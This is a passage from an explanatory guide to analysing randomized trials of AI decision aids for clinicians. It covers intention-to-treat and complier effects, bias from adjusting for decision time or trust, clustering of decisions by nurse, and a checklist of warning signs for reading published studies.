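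### Analysis by assigned arm and by actual use

Some nurses who have the tool won't use it. Clinicians had to click a button to use the first version of Penda's tool, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone assigned to the tool with everyone assigned to work without it, whether or not they used it. This preserves the randomized groups, whereas comparing users with non-users means comparing people who may differ in skill.

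Suppose half of the nurses in each arm are the kind who would open the tool if they had it, and that these nurses are less accurate without it:

| | 10 nurses who would open the tool | 10 nurses who wouldn't | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided arm | 66% | 74% | 70% |
| Aided arm | 76% | 74% | 75% |

Comparing the arms as assigned gives an effect of 75 − 70 = 5 points, which is what a hospital should expect from installing the tool if its nurses behave as those in the trial did. For nurses who open it, the tool adds 76 − 66 = 10 points, but the evaluator can't tell which unaided nurses would have opened it. Comparing the ten users with all 30 non-users across both arms gives 76 − 71.3 = 4.7 points. Dropping the non-users from the aided arm and comparing the rest with the whole unaided arm gives 76 − 70 = 6 points. Both estimates fall short of 10 points because the users were weaker to begin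 with. If the stronger nurses had opened the tool instead, both would be too high.

The evaluator can recover the 10 points by dividing the effect of assignment by the share of aided nurses who used the tool:

5 / 0.5 = 10 points

Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect. The calculation assumes that no unaided nurse used the tool and that having the tool available doesn't affect nurses who don't open it. The result applies only to nurses who would choose to open it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends analysis by assigned arm as the main result and this estimate as a check. It also recommends defining compliance in advance, for example as using the tool on more than 80% of tasks.

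Analyzing everyone assigned to each arm, rather than only those who attended enough sessions, can change a trial's conclusion. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 68.8% of everyone assigned to the chatbots and 55.3% of the control group succeeded at growing cells (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Only the second difference is statistically significant, but that analysis excludes 13 people from one arm and 12 from the other because they missed sessions after assignment. Hong and colleagues rightly treated the first as the main result.

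An analysis labelled "intention-to-treat" can also exclude patients. Agweyu and colleagues say that theirs kept patients whose clinician belonged to the other arm, but according to their counts, they had already removed 254 patients for protocol breaches. The exclusions probably made little difference, because the numbers were similar in the two arms (130 and 124).

### Why adjusting for decision time or trust can mislead

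Adjusting for a mediator such as decision time can make a helpful tool look harmful. In an invented example with 100 cases in each arm, nurses decide easy cases quickly and hard cases slowly with or without the tool. They decide medium cases slowly without it and quickly with it.

| Cases | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Medium | 21 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
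| Hard | 13 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| All | 70 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

The AI helps with every kind of case and adds 5 points overall. Now suppose an analyst "controls for" time by comparing quick decisions with quick ones and slow decisions with slow ones:

| Decisions | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 36 of 40 (90%) | 61 of 70 (87%) | −3 points |
| Slow | 34 of 60 (57%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | −10 points |

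The AI seems to do harm at both speeds because it leads nurses to decide the medium cases quickly instead of slowly. The aided nurses' quick decisions therefore include harder cases, and their slow decisions include only the hardest.

Looking only at high-trust decisions can bias the result in the opposite direction, making the AI seem more helpful than it is. Choudhury and colleagues found that clinicians trust a suggestion less when it is wrong. Suppose the aided nurses report high trust in 70 of their 100 decisions and get 62 of those right, or 89%. Comparing this with the unaided nurses' 70% gives an apparent gain of 19 points for "nurses who trust it". That overstates the 5-point effect over all 100 cases, because the high-trust decisions are mostly those in which the suggestion was right.

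Adjusting for something fixed before the draw, such as a nurse's experience or her general trust in AI beforehand, doesn't have this problem. It can make the estimate more precise and correct for chance imbalances. In the Kenyan trial, slightly more patients had treatment failures with AI (2.2% against 2.0%), but after adjustment for clinic and clinician the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The mix of clinics probably explains much of this reversal. One clinic provided 13% of the control patients but only 2% of the AI patients, while another provided 9% of the control patients and 23% of the AI patients. Adjusting for the clinic is reasonable because the AI had no influence on where patients lived or which clinic they visited. Still, the adjusted interval ran from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't establish a benefit. A separate draw within each clinic, as in the earlier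 Penda study, would probably have made the raw comparison easier to trust.

### Many decisions by the same nurse

The 40 nurses make 2,400 decisions, but a nurse who does well on one case tends to do well on others. Her 60 decisions therefore provide less information about the AI than 60 decisions by 60 different nurses. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one person's decisions are:

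ρ = variance between nurses / (variance between nurses + variance within nurses)

It is 0 if all nurses are equally accurate, and 1 if each nurse is either always right or always wrong. When nurses are the unit of randomisation and each rates m cases, the correlation inflates the variance of the estimate by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 60 cases and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.05 = 3.95, so the 2,400 decisions carry as much information as about 608 independent ones (2,400 / 3.95). Even a correlation this small means that nurses' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 10 points, close to the spread in the earlier examples once differences between hospitals are included.

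If the AI seems to add 5 points, an analyst who treats all the decisions as independent gets a 95% interval of about 1 to 9 points and reports a significant benefit, but the correct interval is about −2 to 12 points, which includes zero.

Adding more cases per nurse helps little. If each nurse rated 600 cases instead of 60, the 24,000 decisions would carry about as much information as 775 independent ones, and 40 nurses can't provide more than the equivalent of 40 / 0.05 = 800. Recruiting another 40 nurses, with 60 cases each, would provide the equivalent of about 1,215. This calculation doesn't apply if each nurse works both with and without the tool, because most of the difference between nurses then cancels out.

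The correlation also depends on the outcome. Agweyu and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a correlation of only about 0.006. The clinician affects whether a patient recovers within 14 days much less than the nurse affects triage accuracy.

An analyst can allow for repeated decisions with a model that has a term for each nurse and each case:

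log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × AI + nurse + case

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and AI is 1 with the tool and 0 without it. The nurse term is positive for better-than-average nurses, the case term is positive for easier-than-average cases, and both terms average zero. If a is 0.85 and b is 0.25, an average nurse gets an average case right 70% of the time without the tool and 75% with it. For a stronger nurse whose term is 0.5, the figures are 79% and 83%.

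The case term matters because all 40 nurses rate the same 60 cases. If the tool helps a great deal on three asthma cases, the benefit will appear in 60 decisions by the 20 aided nurses, but those decisions involve only three patients. To draw conclusions about other cases, the analyst should also let the AI's effect vary from case to case. This usually widens the interval, which is appropriate because 60 cases are a small sample of the patients a hospital sees.

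### A checklist for reading a published study

The checklist covers the design first, then the conduct of the trial and the analysis. Statistics can rarely correct a failure in the first three items. A warning sign means that a confounder is possible, but the reader still has to judge whether it is large enough to matter. In the Kenyan trial, for example, a software error gave some control clinicians access to the AI, but this affected only 45 of thousands of patient visits.

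| | Warning sign | What may explain the result instead of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No unaided group worked over the same period | Practice, fatigue or a change in the cases |
| 2 | People chose their arm, or staff could predict the next assignment | More skilled people or easier cases in one arm |
| 3 | Each arm had only one or two hospitals | Differences in staffing, training or patients |
| 4 | Only the aided arm got training, coaching or a better screen | The extra help |
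| 5 | The arms had different time limits, shifts or session lengths | Time pressure or fatigue |
| 6 | The arms read different versions of the cases or instructions | Wording or missing information |
| 7 | Everyone worked unaided first and aided second | Practice or memory of the cases |
| 8 | The unaided people had recently lost a tool they relied on | Loss of skill from earlier AI use |
| 9 | People revised their answers after seeing advice, and nobody revised without it | A second look |
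| 10 | The researchers didn't say what the unaided arm could use, or didn't check | Hidden AI use or shared advice |
| 11 | The report gives no model version or dates | An update during the trial |
| 12 | One arm lost more people or unfinished tasks than the other | Uneven dropout |
| 13 | The main result covers only people who used the tool or finished the study | Differences between users and non-users |
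| 14 | The analysis adjusts for time, trust or anything else measured after assignment | A bias created by the adjustment |
| 15 | The analysis treats every decision as independent | Chance differences between a few people |
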